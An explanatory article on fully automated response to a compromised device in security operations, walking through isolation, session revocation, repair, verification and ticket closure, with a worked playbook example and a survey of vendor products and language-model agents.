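# Automated response to a malicious device: isolating, patching, notifying and closing the ticket without a person

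## What is an automated response to a malicious device?

An automated response to a malicious device is a series of actions that security software takes after a detection tool flags a computer or other equipment as hostile or compromised. In its fullest form, the software disconnects the device from the network, repairs it, notifies the people concerned and closes the incident record, without a person approving or checking any step. An organisation can also automate just one of these actions and leave the rest to staff.

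An organisation's security team watches for attacks and handles them. Many organisations call this team a security operations centre, or SOC. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual ranks. Junior analysts sort incoming warnings and pass the harder ones to a second tier, which investigates and repairs. The most experienced analysts handle major incidents and search for attackers that no tool has detected.

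### The tools and the terms

In an ordinary case, an employee opens an attachment on a company laptop, and a hidden program starts copying stored passwords. The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on the machine and can carry out commands from the security team. The software matches the program's behaviour against its rules and raises an alert, a message that something may be malicious, though many alerts are wrong.

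The alert goes to a SIEM (security information and event management), a central store of logs from many systems that an analyst can search. A search might show that the laptop contacted an unfamiliar server a minute later. Meanwhile, a ticket opens to record the incident from the first alert until a person or a program closes the ticket. The next step is the verdict, which classifies the alert as malicious, benign or undecided. If the verdict is malicious, an early action is often isolation, which cuts the device off from the network but usually leaves a management channel open.

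A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs these steps by calling other tools in the order set by a playbook, a written sequence of steps and branches for one kind of incident. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM collects and analyses logs, and only a SOAR acts on the result.

"Playbook" has two meanings in this literature. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a playbook as a list of tasks for people to perform. The Australian Signals Directorate uses the word for something the platform applies by itself. The difference matters when an organisation automates a playbook written for people, because some steps may rely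 on judgement that a program doesn't have.

### Three things called a malicious device

The tools fit best when the device is a company computer that an attacker has compromised. The organisation owns it, knows who uses it and has endpoint software on it, so the team can isolate it remotely, examine it, repair it and return it. If the alert was wrong, the main harm is that one employee cannot work for a while, unless the computer is a server that others depend on.

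An unknown device on the network, such as a visitor's laptop or a small computer plugged into a meeting-room socket, is a different problem. It runs none of the organisation's software, so it cannot receive an isolation command. The organisation should not patch a machine it does not own, and it may not know whom to notify. It can refuse the connection at the switch or wireless access point, but someone then has to find the device. Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring for rogue networks inside buildings, and they note that responders may need physical access to the premises. They also recommend sending devices with missing patches or malware to a separate remediation environment before granting them access, though this works much less well for a stranger's laptop than for a known one.

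The third case is a misbehaving appliance, such as a camera, that the organisation owns but that cannot run endpoint software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly summary of investigations by Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes this difficulty for routers and remote-access gateways. These devices have little storage and do not support ordinary security tools, so investigators find few traces on them. Some of the malware Mandiant found on them routinely survives both a reboot and a standard clean-up. A patch may not exist yet either. The report estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the manufacturer releases a fix.

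The response to a malicious appliance has to happen in the network around it, and may end with replacing the appliance. The effects of disconnecting an appliance also vary far more than with laptops, from losing a camera's picture to cutting off everyone who works through a remote-access gateway.

### Where the sequence sits in incident response

The NIST guide (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3), which replaced a 2012 edition, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, including a routine login. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or one that breaks or is about to break laws or security policies. Most of the argument over automation is about who decides that an event has become an incident, and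 what may be done to the device before anyone is sure.

The 2012 edition described incident response as a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were then relatively rare and usually over within a day or two, but are now frequent and often take weeks or months to recover from. The new edition therefore organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. People feed back lessons from all six functions as soon as they learn them, instead of waiting until the end as in the old loop.

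In this scheme, isolation is a form of containment and belongs to Respond, as does notification. Patching falls under two functions, because fixing the vulnerability the attacker used counts as eradication (Respond) and installing patches is also listed among the recovery tasks. Closing a ticket is not listed. The nearest equivalent is declaring the end of recovery, which should follow set criteria and comes with a written account of the incident and the actions taken.

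NIST's guide suggests that organisations consider letting their technology contain some incidents automatically, for instance by moving a compromised computer to an isolated remediation network. It more firmly recommends letting incident handlers choose containment actions by hand, "instead of or in addition to" the automated ones. It treats eradication in the same way. The guide also recommends a preliminary review of each new report to verify that an incident has occurred, but does not specify that a person must carry out the review.

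### Who or what chooses the steps

The simplest automated response is a fixed script. For example, if endpoint software reports known ransomware on a machine that is not on the list of servers, the script isolates the machine, opens a ticket and messages the user. Anyone can read the script in advance and see everything it can do, but it works poorly in situations its writer did not foresee.

Some designs keep the script but use a language model to make the decision at one branch. The model receives the alert and the surrounding logs and returns a verdict, which the script uses to choose its next step. The script still lists every possible action, but nobody can tell from reading it which of them a given alert will trigger.

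In an agent, the model also chooses the steps. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, distinguishes an agent from a bare model by its use of a loop. A bare model returns one response to one prompt, while an agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before selecting the next. For example, an agent could search the SIEM, look up the laptop's owner, isolate the laptop, notice that traffic still flows and add a block at the firewall, without anyone having specified that order. It can use only the tools and permissions that its operators grant. Nie and colleagues find that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They also find that researchers use the word "agent" loosely, sometimes for a single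 model with a tool attached, so the label alone doesn't reliably indicate how much freedom a system has.

### Where a person can stand

A person can be involved in an automated response at different points. The sequence may stop at an approval gate until someone allows the next action. Someone may instead monitor the sequence and be able to stop it, so each action goes ahead unless they object. Or a person may only read the record afterwards, if anyone reads it at all. A step runs unattended when no one approves or reviews it before it takes effect. This doesn't depend on how the software chooses its steps, so even a ten-line script can run unattended for years, and an elaborate agent can be set to require permission for every action.

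Having a person watch the automated response may be a sensible middle course if they have time to intervene. If isolation takes effect within seconds, the watcher can only undo it. Intervening only afterwards is tolerable for a laptop, which the team can reconnect, but less so for a message that has already gone to four hundred employees. Nelson and colleagues expect an organisation to settle some of this in advance. They write that most response policies state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and that senior leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service.

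### Why organisations take the person out

The case for removing the person is that attackers may move faster than anyone can approve a response, and alerts may arrive faster than anyone can read them. Companies that sell automated response products supply most of the numbers behind both claims.

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint software, measures breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access and the move to another system. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. An analyst who is watching the screen can approve an isolation within 29 minutes, but not reliably within 27 seconds.

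Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. Kutscher, whose employer also sells security products and services, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But 22 seconds is a poor estimate of how long a defender has before the damage starts. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The time also fell partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware itself. In one case that Help Net Security recounts, roughly 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity.

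A quick response also doesn't help until there is an alert. In Kutscher's figures, median dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 days to 14. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. Some fast attacks also leave no device worth isolating. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that talked its way into employees' sign-on accounts by telephone and went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. The group took the data from online services, so isolating an employee's laptop would probably have changed nothing.

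Surveys give very different figures for daily alert volume. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) presents a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI to security teams. The median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, but the largest ones raised the mean to nearly 1,000. CIO Dive reports an average of 4,330 from a survey of 649 practitioners commissioned by Crogl, another AI vendor. Techzine reports a survey of 1,450 professionals by the vendor Vectra AI, which found 2,992 in 2025, down from 3,832 the year before. These surveys may not count the same things as alerts, and a typical organisation could receive a hundred a day even if the average is in the thousands.

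How unmanageable the workload looks depends on which alert count is used. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by TandemTrace, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. The same calculation gives about two analysts for Kohgadai's median organisation, plus enough staff to cover nights and weekends.

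A better argument for automation is that many alerts get no human attention. The Crogl survey found that teams investigated 37% of their alerts, according to CIO Dive, and the Vectra survey found 63% unaddressed. The Prophet figure is lower, at 28% uninvestigated, but Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) adds that 60% of the respondents said an alert nobody had investigated later became a material incident. These figures come from vendors' surveys and rely on people's recollections. Still, if they are even roughly right, the fair comparison for an unattended response is often no response at all, and only sometimes a careful analyst's response.

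Software already decides what most analysts see. CrowdStrike's threat hunters start from more than 14 million detection leads a day across all customers and send about 36,000 notifications a year, or about one for every 140,000 leads.

SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a sponsored survey with 444 responses, found that 79% of security operations centres (SOCs) use AI or machine learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In the survey's announcement, SANS Institute (2026) reports that 24% of leaders named poor visibility across the organisation as their biggest barrier, ahead of staff shortages and gaps in automation.

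Poor visibility is also a reason for caution about automating. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that a SOAR platform can match the speed of automated attacks, but warns that a badly configured one may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate users or systems. An unattended playbook acts on the same false alarms that wear analysts out. The agency therefore considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an established SIEM or an experienced security team, which often have the fewest people to read the alerts.

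## What happens between the alert and the closed ticket?

In a fictional example, an accountant opens an attachment that looks like an invoice, and a hidden program on her laptop, FIN-LT-014, contacts a server that an attacker controls. At 10:02 the company's firewall finds the server on a list of known attack infrastructure and raises an alert. A playbook then runs every step through closing the ticket, without anyone approving or reviewing them.

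| Time and step | Input | Tool called | Output | What must be true before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 Gather context | A network address, the attacker's server, a time | SIEM, reputation service | Related log entries, a score for the server | The logs cover the minutes around the alert |
| 10:03 Match the device | The network address and the time | Log of address assignments, device inventory | A device identifier and an owner | FIN-LT-014 held that address at 10:02 |
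| 10:04 Verdict | The context and the laptop's recorded activity | A fixed rule or a language model | Malicious, benign or undecided | The evidence concerns this laptop and supports the verdict |
| 10:05 Isolation | The device identifier and the owner's account | Endpoint software, network equipment, sign-on service | A status for each command | The laptop reaches only the management channel, and old sessions no longer work |
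| 10:06 Notification | The owner's name and the ticket | Messaging or telephone | A sent message | She received it by a route the attacker cannot read |
| 10:06 Evidence capture | The device identifier | Endpoint software | A package of logs and system data | The package is complete and stored off the laptop |
| 10:20 Repair | The findings so far | Endpoint software, patching tool | Removed files, installed patches | No malicious program remains, and the attacker's way in is shut |
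| 10:55 Verification | The device identifier and the attacker's server | SIEM, malware scan | Search and scan results | Nothing in the company still contacts the server |
| 11:00 Release | The device identifier and the account | Endpoint software, sign-on service | Normal access | The laptop is online and behaves normally |
| 11:05 Closure | The record of every step | Ticketing system | A closed ticket | The record matches what happened |

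A tool can usually confirm that it ran a command, but it can much less often confirm that the condition in the last column holds.

### From the alert to a verdict

A firewall alert contains very little information, in this case only the address 10.20.4.31, the attacker's server and a time. The playbook searches the SIEM for other entries with the same address or server. The search might show that two more laptops contacted the server that morning, or that half the company did because the server also hosts a popular website. The reputation service adds a score based on the server's history.

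The playbook then has to identify which laptop was using the address 10.20.4.31. Most office networks assign addresses to devices for a limited time and reuse them afterwards, so an address identifies a device only at a given time. The network logs these assignments, and the playbook needs the entry for 10:02, even if it runs the lookup several minutes later. That entry gives the hardware address of a network card, which the company's inventory links to FIN-LT-014 and the accountant.

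Alerts from endpoint software mostly avoid this problem, because the program that raises the alert runs on the laptop and can attach the laptop's identifier. In the search tool of Defender, Microsoft's endpoint software, an analyst uses that identifier to direct response actions at devices. Other tools don't require it. A ready-made isolation playbook from Palo Alto Networks, which sells a SOAR platform, takes a device identifier, a hostname or a network address, and lists all three as optional. This makes the playbook easier to connect to a firewall alert, but it also means that a laptop can be selected for isolation by address alone.

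The simplest way to decide whether to isolate a device is to compare a risk score with a threshold. *Automating detection and response outcomes using Cisco XDR and Generative AI* (Sardana and Dozier, 2024) presents a playbook for nearly the same case, in which a laptop with ransomware looks up a malicious domain. The playbook extracts the user, the laptop and the domain from the incident, fetches a risk score for the domain and isolates the laptop if the score is above 90. Because the score describes only the domain, the playbook could also isolate the laptop of an employee who looked up the domain out of curiosity.

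Choosing a response can take longer than carrying it out. Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender automatically isolated a computer. The isolation took effect 128 seconds after the first alerts. Defender spent the first 102 seconds correlating alerts and choosing an action, and the isolation playbook took 12 seconds to run.

Microsoft sells the product and picked the case, so the timeline shows what is possible, not what is typical. The 128 seconds start at the first detection, and it is unclear how long the attacker had before that. The timeline puts the user's opening of the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, but a list of attack techniques in the same account puts it at about 09:23:20.

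### Isolation on the laptop itself

At 10:05 the playbook sends an isolation command to the endpoint software on FIN-LT-014. The software usually isolates the laptop with a host firewall, a filter in the operating system that allows or drops each piece of network traffic. It loads rules that drop everything except its own connection to the management service. On Linux machines, Trend Micro tells customers to enable iptables or nftables, two standard traffic filters, so that its isolation command can work. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, Defender keeps monitoring an isolated device through the remaining connection. Collecting evidence, repairing the laptop and releasing it later also depend on that connection.

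An isolated laptop can easily lose its connection to Defender's service by accident. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support article from Red Canary, which runs detection and response for its customers, describes how this happens to laptops that send all their traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the company network. The user has to disconnect the VPN before anyone can release the laptop. A release also takes effect only when the laptop next checks in, because the Defender program on the laptop initiates every connection to the service. Isolation presumably has the same limit, so a laptop asleep in a bag at 10:05 would not be isolated until someone opens it.

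Isolation doesn't stop programs that are already running on the laptop. The accountant's hidden program can still collect passwords, delete logs and set itself to start again after a reboot. Ransomware that already has its key can go on encrypting the local disk. Microsoft claims in the QNET account that isolation breaks "rapid encryption", but this can only be true of files on shared drives, or of ransomware that must first fetch a key from its server. An attacker with administrator rights may also be able to remove the firewall rules or stop the endpoint software. Isolating the laptop at 10:05 also can't bring back data that left at 10:03.

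Microsoft offers a separate action that lets a device run only programs signed by Microsoft. That would stop many hidden programs, but perhaps not the one at QNET, because the attacker used mshta.exe, a signed Windows tool.

Many organisations don't want complete isolation. Defender has a selective mode that can leave Outlook and Teams working. *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* (amibarayev, 2025), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes further exclusions for chosen devices, processes and network addresses, so that management tools keep running. With the right exclusions, the accountant can read a message about what has happened and the patching tool can reach her laptop. But each exclusion is also a route the attacker may be able to use. If the hidden program can send mail through her Outlook, it can still do so when selective isolation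 leaves Outlook working.

### Isolation from outside the laptop

The network can block the device instead. This works for devices without endpoint software, and it doesn't rely on a compromised machine to enforce rules against itself. An access-control system has the switch shut off the laptop's port or move that port to a quarantine segment, a part of the network where devices can reach little beyond a repair server. Wireless equipment can do the same to a wireless connection.

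Shutting the port also cuts the management channel, so someone has to fetch the laptop to collect evidence. A quarantine segment can keep the channel open, but infected machines inside it may attack each other unless the segment also blocks traffic between its members. Neither method works if the laptop switches to another connection. If the accountant loses her connection and joins her phone's hotspot to finish a payment run, the hidden program can reach its server again. One port may also serve several devices, for example through a small switch under a desk, and shutting it then cuts off her neighbours too. The playbook also has to look up the right port in another record that may be out of date.

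Other computers can also block the suspect device. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a blog post, Defender's "contain" action makes every other computer with Defender refuse traffic to and from that device. Microsoft also documents an automatic version, still in preview, that works by network address. Containment slows an attack's spread to colleagues' computers, and it works against a stranger's laptop. It doesn't cut the suspect device's own internet connection, so FIN-LT-014 would stay in contact with the attacker's server. Printers and other equipment without Defender wouldn't block the device's traffic.

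### Sessions and passwords

None of these methods affects credentials that the attacker has already copied. After the accountant signs in to an online service, her browser holds a token, a piece of data that lets her continue without retyping her password. Anyone who copies the token may be able to use it from another computer, even if her laptop is isolated. The playbook therefore also has the company's sign-on service revoke her sessions, reset her password or disable her account. Microsoft says Defender can suspend a user automatically, and argues in its write-up on QNET that isolating only the device or only the user leaves gaps.

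Revoking sessions does not always take effect immediately. Some services accept a token until it expires, often about an hour after sign-in, without checking whether the sign-on service has revoked it. Revocation does not affect services with their own separate logins. An attacker may also have set up a rule that forwards the user's mail, or registered another phone for sign-in, and either can survive a password reset. If the playbook acts only on the account, the hidden program on the laptop keeps running and can steal the new password when the user types it.

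### From isolation to closure

Notifying the accountant and capturing evidence can both start at 10:06. The message should reach her quickly, or she may reboot the laptop or look for another connection. It should not depend on the laptop or on a mailbox that the attacker may be reading. Evidence capture has to finish before repair starts, because cleaning a machine removes traces. In Defender, the playbook can capture evidence by remotely requesting an "investigation package", if the subscription includes that action. Microsoft's list of manual response actions for Defender's Plan 1 includes isolation but not this package, so a playbook written for the fuller plan could isolate a laptop and then fail at the next command.

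Repair is necessary even when isolation works. At QNET, the attacker had prepared ways to persist on the computer before Defender cut it off. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity after isolation, but this doesn't show that the computer was clean. At 10:55 the playbook should therefore check for signs that the repair failed, such as a malicious file that has returned or a new attempt to reach the server.

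Microsoft advises operators to complete the investigation before releasing an isolated device, because releasing it too early could let the attacker resume. But iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that automatic isolation ends by itself after a defined window unless an operator ends it sooner. This helps someone whose laptop Defender isolated by mistake, but it also reconnects an infected machine if the repair has stalled and nobody is watching.

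### The sequence as a machine-readable playbook

*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, published in 2023 by the standards body OASIS, defines a common format for writing down such a sequence of steps, so that organisations can share playbooks between platforms. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before they run in a new environment.

The format has eight types of step. A playbook begins with a start step and finishes with an end step. An action step contains the commands to run, and a playbook-action step runs another playbook. A parallel step runs several branches at once and waits for all of them. The other three control the order: an if-condition chooses between two branches, a switch-condition chooses among several, and a while-condition repeats a branch for as long as something is true. The accountant's case needs six of the eight. In this simplified version, "success"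 and "failure" stand for the format's on_success and on_failure pointers:

```
any failure without its own branch: go to hand_over

start        start            next: find_device

find_device  action           look up who held ip_address at alert_time
                              result: device_id
                              success: judge       failure: hand_over

judge        action           score the server, search the SIEM
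                              result: verdict      <-- an agent could go here
                              success: decide      failure: hand_over

decide       if-condition     verdict = "malicious"
                              true: isolate        false: hand_over

isolate      action           contain device_id, timeout 60 seconds
                              success: secure      failure: quarantine

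quarantine   action           move the laptop's switch port to quarantine
                              success: secure      failure: hand_over

secure       parallel         revoke sessions + notify owner + collect evidence
                              success: repair      failure: hand_over

repair       playbook-action  run "clean and patch a laptop" on device_id
                              success: verify      failure: hand_over

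verify       action           count connections from device_id to the server
                              since isolation
                              result: contacts
                              success: clean       failure: hand_over

clean        if-condition     contacts = 0
                              true: release        false: hand_over

release      action           lift the isolation, restore the account
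                              success: close       failure: hand_over

close        action           close the ticket
                              success: end         failure: hand_over

hand_over    action (manual)  assign the ticket to the analyst on duty
                              next: end

end          end
```

A real CACAO file is longer, because every step needs a unique identifier and every branch needs its own end step, but the logic is the same. For example, if the isolation command takes longer than a minute, that counts as a failure, and the playbook tries the switch port instead.

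OASIS's CACAO playbook format leaves it to each implementation to determine whether a step has succeeded, failed or completed. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, the documentation for software that runs CACAO playbooks, assigns that decision to whichever component executes the step. For an isolation step, "success" might mean that the endpoint service accepted the request, that the laptop received it, or that the laptop's traffic has stopped.

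This is why the sketch needs both "verify" and "clean". The search in "verify" succeeds if it runs, even if it finds fifty new connections to the attacker's server. Without the if-condition after it, the playbook would release the laptop whatever the search found. A similar mistake is possible in "decide" because CACAO makes the false branch of an if-condition optional. If that branch were left out and the isolation step came after the condition instead of inside the true branch, the playbook would isolate the laptop whatever the verdict was.

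OASIS defines a "manual" command as a task for a human or "a system that acts on behalf of a human". An organisation could therefore assign "hand_over" to a language model without changing the playbook, and the file would still describe the step as manual. Whether a person must actually approve an action depends on the platform's settings. In Red Canary's playbook editor, for instance, approval for an isolation action is an optional tick box. If the playbook's author leaves it unticked, the action runs as soon as the trigger fires.

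### Where an agent would replace a branch

The most limited role for a language model is in the "judge" step. Unlike a threshold on one score, a model can take into account that the accountant had just opened an attachment from an unknown sender. In the CACAO format, an "agent" is any person, program or device that executes a command, not necessarily a language model.

Sardana and Dozier also describe a much freer design, where an agent built on the language model GPT-4 Turbo replaces nearly the whole diagram. A workflow sends the model its instructions, the incident and a list of tools, then runs the tools the model calls until the model makes no more calls. The tools include domain lookup, endpoint control, messaging and incident notes. The instructions require the model to write its plan into the incident record before it investigates or changes anything.

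Sardana and Dozier point out that the fixed version handles only one kind of incident and needs separate error handling at every step. The design addresses these limits by using an agent, which receives errors as ordinary tool results and can try something else. Sardana and Dozier still recommend fixed rules where the inputs are consistent and the path has to be highly predictable.

Two details of the design matter for running it unattended. Task approval is listed among the tools that the agent can call, so unless something outside the agent enforces approval, a task goes through it only if the model calls that tool. Sardana and Dozier also advise limiting the length of tool responses, because the endpoint product can return very large ones. That is sensible, but the workflow could cut off an entry that would have changed the verdict.

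### What OpenC2 adds

CACAO describes the order of steps, but the wording of each command depends on the tool that receives it. Commands can be written in OpenC2, another OASIS standard, which gives different manufacturers' products a shared vocabulary. According to the May 2024 draft of OpenC2 version 2.0, a command needs an action and a target. For the accountant's laptop, the action is "contain" and the target is a device, named by hostname or by its identifier in an inventory. Later steps can use "update" to install software, "remediate" to eliminate a vulnerability and "restore" to return a system to an earlier known state.

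A command can also carry a start time, a stop time or a duration. If the sender gives none of them, the command starts immediately and never expires, so a sender who forgets the duration leaves the device isolated until another command releases it.

The receiving tool returns a numeric status code. Code 102 means it has accepted the command but not finished, 200 means the command succeeded, 404 means it found nothing matching, and 501 means it doesn't support the function. The sender can request a reply on receipt or on completion, and completion is the default. These codes are clearer than a generic "success" message, provided the playbook doesn't treat 102 as 200.

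An OpenC2 command can also identify its target by network address, either a single address or a range. Adding "/24" to 192.168.17.0 expands the target from one address to 256. A small formatting error in an earlier step could therefore direct a command meant for one laptop at every device on a floor.

The draft standard assumes that someone has already detected the event, decided to act and established that the action is warranted, and it doesn't check whether a command is a good idea. It recommends digital signatures so that the receiving tool can check who sent a command and that nobody altered it, but a correctly signed command to isolate the wrong laptop would still pass.

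### How an early error reaches the closed ticket

If each step in a five-step sequence works 97% of the time and failures are independent, all five work in about 86% of runs (0.97⁵), so roughly one run in seven has at least one failure. For the ten steps in the table, the success rate falls to 74%. To get 99% of ten-step runs completely right, each step would have to work about 99.9% of the time. The 97% is only an illustration, and the reliability of real steps will vary widely.

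Assuming that the steps fail independently is also unrealistic, because each step uses what earlier steps produced. Dependence doesn't necessarily reduce the share of runs that are entirely right. That share would be 97% if the same 3% of incidents spoiled all five steps, and 85% if no two failures fell in the same run. Dependence makes a bigger difference to how the bad runs look afterwards.

Suppose now that in the accountant's case the firewall sends its alerts in batches, and this one arrives at 10:12. By then she has moved from a meeting room to her desk, the network has given her laptop a new address, and a recruiter's laptop has 10.20.4.31. Because of a small mistake in the playbook, "find_device" looks up which device has the address now instead of which device had it at 10:02.

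The lookup counts as a success because it returns a valid identifier, but the identifier belongs to the recruiter's laptop instead of the accountant's. The verdict is still "malicious", since it rests mainly on the reputation of the attacker's server. The endpoint software isolates the recruiter's laptop and returns 200, and the sign-on service revokes the recruiter's sessions. The evidence tool collects a complete package from a healthy machine. The repair tool finds nothing to remove and installs a pending update. The "Verify" step finds no connections from that laptop to the server, the laptop is released from isolation, and the ticket closes with ten successful steps on record. The recruiter has lost about an hour, and the accountant's laptop is still in contact with the attacker.

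This can also happen without reused addresses. Several people may share one address behind a remote-access gateway, so the lookup returns the gateway. An inventory may still link a hostname to a laptop that the company replaced last year.

When an automated run acts on the wrong laptop, its log does not show the error. If the matching step silently picks the wrong laptop in 3% of runs, and each of four later steps carries out its command 99.9% of the time, about 3.4% of runs go wrong. In nearly nine out of ten of those, the log contains no failure. Making the later tools more reliable would barely help, because they were already following the playbook correctly. A team that measures its automation by the share of steps that report success would see a figure above 99%.

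Some errors of this kind are easy to catch with a check that doesn't reuse the suspect identifier. "Verify" could count connections to the attacker's server from any device in the company, which would have shown the accountant's laptop still connecting from its new address. The playbook could also stop if the evidence package contained no trace of an attack. Or, before isolating anything, it could require the chosen laptop's own endpoint records to show a connection to that server at 10:02. The recruiter's laptop would fail that test, but so would a compromised laptop on which the attacker had switched off the recording. The playbook would then have to isolate the compromised laptop on weaker evidence or leave it connected until a person looked.

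## How much of this can today's products and research agents do?

Several commercial products can isolate a device without human approval, and at least one lets a playbook close an alert on an AI agent's verdict alone. Research agents attempt to plan the whole recovery, from isolation to restored service. But four papers on such agents, published in 2025 and 2026 by an overlapping group of researchers, report tests only on recorded incidents or small test networks, where a mistake does no real harm.

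### What the products run without approval

Microsoft Defender has a built-in unattended response, automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from devices, accounts, email and online services into one incident. It identifies the devices and accounts the attacker is using and acts on them without a playbook from the customer. It can isolate or contain devices, disable accounts, or leave an account active and have protected computers block that user. Microsoft still offers automatic isolation as a preview, and iTnews reports that the company intends it for employee workstations managed by Defender.

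Microsoft's attack disruption stops at containment, leaving investigation, repair and reconnection to the security team. It could isolate the accountant's laptop at 10:05, but not repair it at 10:20 or close the ticket at 11:05.

Customers sort devices into groups and give each group an automation level, which determines whether Defender's automated investigations repair threats at once or wait for approval. Microsoft recommends the "full" level. Administrators who want a person to approve actions can easily misread the "semi" level, because attack disruption still runs without approval there. To prevent that, they have to set the group to "no automated response" or exclude particular devices, users or network addresses, both of which Microsoft discourages.

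Microsoft justifies this by claiming, based on its own production data, that its containment actions have a precision of at least 99%, so at most one in a hundred would hit something that wasn't part of an attack. It runs new detectors in an audit mode first and releases them gradually. To decide whether a detection was right, the company combines expert review with machine learning outputs and correlations between products, so some of the evidence that an action was correct may come from the same kinds of signals that triggered it.

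In Google Security Operations, customers build their own response playbooks. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes a playbook step in which an AI agent investigates an alert and returns a verdict of true or false positive, with a confidence level. In Google's example, the playbook responds to a true positive with actions such as isolating the computer or blocking the user. If the verdict is a false positive, the playbook closes the alert when the agent's confidence is high and sends it to an analyst when it is lower. If the customer sets the agent step to run automatically, this playbook can isolate a device or close an alert without anyone reviewing the verdict.

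Google's example requires high confidence to close an alert but not to isolate a computer. That makes sense if a missed attack is much worse than a disconnected laptop, but less so if the computer is a server that others depend on. A customer can add a confidence test to the isolation branch, because the playbook can read the confidence value.

The customer also chooses whether the playbook stops or skips the agent and continues with the next step if the agent can't process an alert. Skipping is risky if the next step expects a verdict, because the outcome then depends on how the playbook handles a missing value. An automatic retry option covers failures of the agent's whole run, but not failures of individual tools. An agent could presumably reach a verdict even if one of its log searches failed.

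Palo Alto Networks gives the agent more freedom but requires approval for some actions. Its *Agentic Response (Preview)* explains how a rule in the Cortex XSIAM platform can start an agent with a written prompt. The agent chooses its own steps and pauses before any action marked sensitive until a person approves or declines it. How much it does unattended depends on which actions are marked, so it can isolate a device without approval if isolation isn't one of them. The feature is off by default, and customers have to request access.

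Palo Alto Networks suggests letting the agent choose which pre-approved playbook to run. A person has then approved the playbook in general, but not necessarily its use on this particular device. By default, the agent receives only an issue's identifier, name, description, severity and category. For the firewall alert about the accountant's laptop, that might leave out when the laptop held its address, unless the customer adds that to the prompt. The company still recommends ordinary playbooks for complex, predictable work.

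SentinelOne, which sells endpoint software, lets customers decide where its Purple AI system may act alone and where it needs sign-off. Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* carries the company's announcement. A workflow can start an AI investigation, pass the findings to a language model that chooses the next step, and run blocks of actions the security team wrote earlier. At the time, SentinelOne expected to release these workflow features later that quarter.

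| Product | What can run unattended | What waits for a person | How to reverse an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender, attack disruption | Isolating or containing a device, disabling or containing a user | Repair and reconnection | Release the device or re-enable the user in Defender; automatic isolation also expires |
| Google Security Operations | Investigation, then isolation, blocking or closure if the playbook includes them | Agent steps set to manual, and branches that lead to an analyst | Probably a separate command in the tool that acted |
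| Palo Alto Cortex XSIAM (preview) | Any action not marked sensitive | Actions marked sensitive | Probably a separate command in the tool that acted |
| SentinelOne | Whatever the customer permits | Whatever the customer reserves for sign-off | The company calls every AI action "overrideable" |

Microsoft gives the clearest instructions for undoing an action. According to its *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, an operator selects the contained device in the incident view and releases it, or selects the disabled user and enables the account. The small-business version also has an "Undo" option in its action history. The guides to Google's and Palo Alto's agent features don't describe a way to undo an action.

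Undoing a mistaken isolation restores the device's connection, but someone has to notice the mistake first, and the accountant has still missed the payment run. A company can also undo a response by accident. Microsoft warns that some companies run scripts to keep every active employee's account enabled, and such a script could re-enable an account that attack disruption had just disabled, while the attacker was still using it.

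### How many organisations leave it unattended

There doesn't appear to be an independent survey of how many customers let software isolate devices without approval. The available figures come from companies that sell these products, and most are about AI in general rather than isolation.

The most direct evidence comes from *Cybersecurity Operations*, a chapter of a 2026 survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products. In it, 14% of respondents said the AI in their own security operations could act independently, including taking some remediation actions. Another 70% said it could act with human approval, and 13% said it only made recommendations. Executives were more likely than security architects to report high autonomy (18% compared with 9%). They may be overestimating what their own organisations allow.

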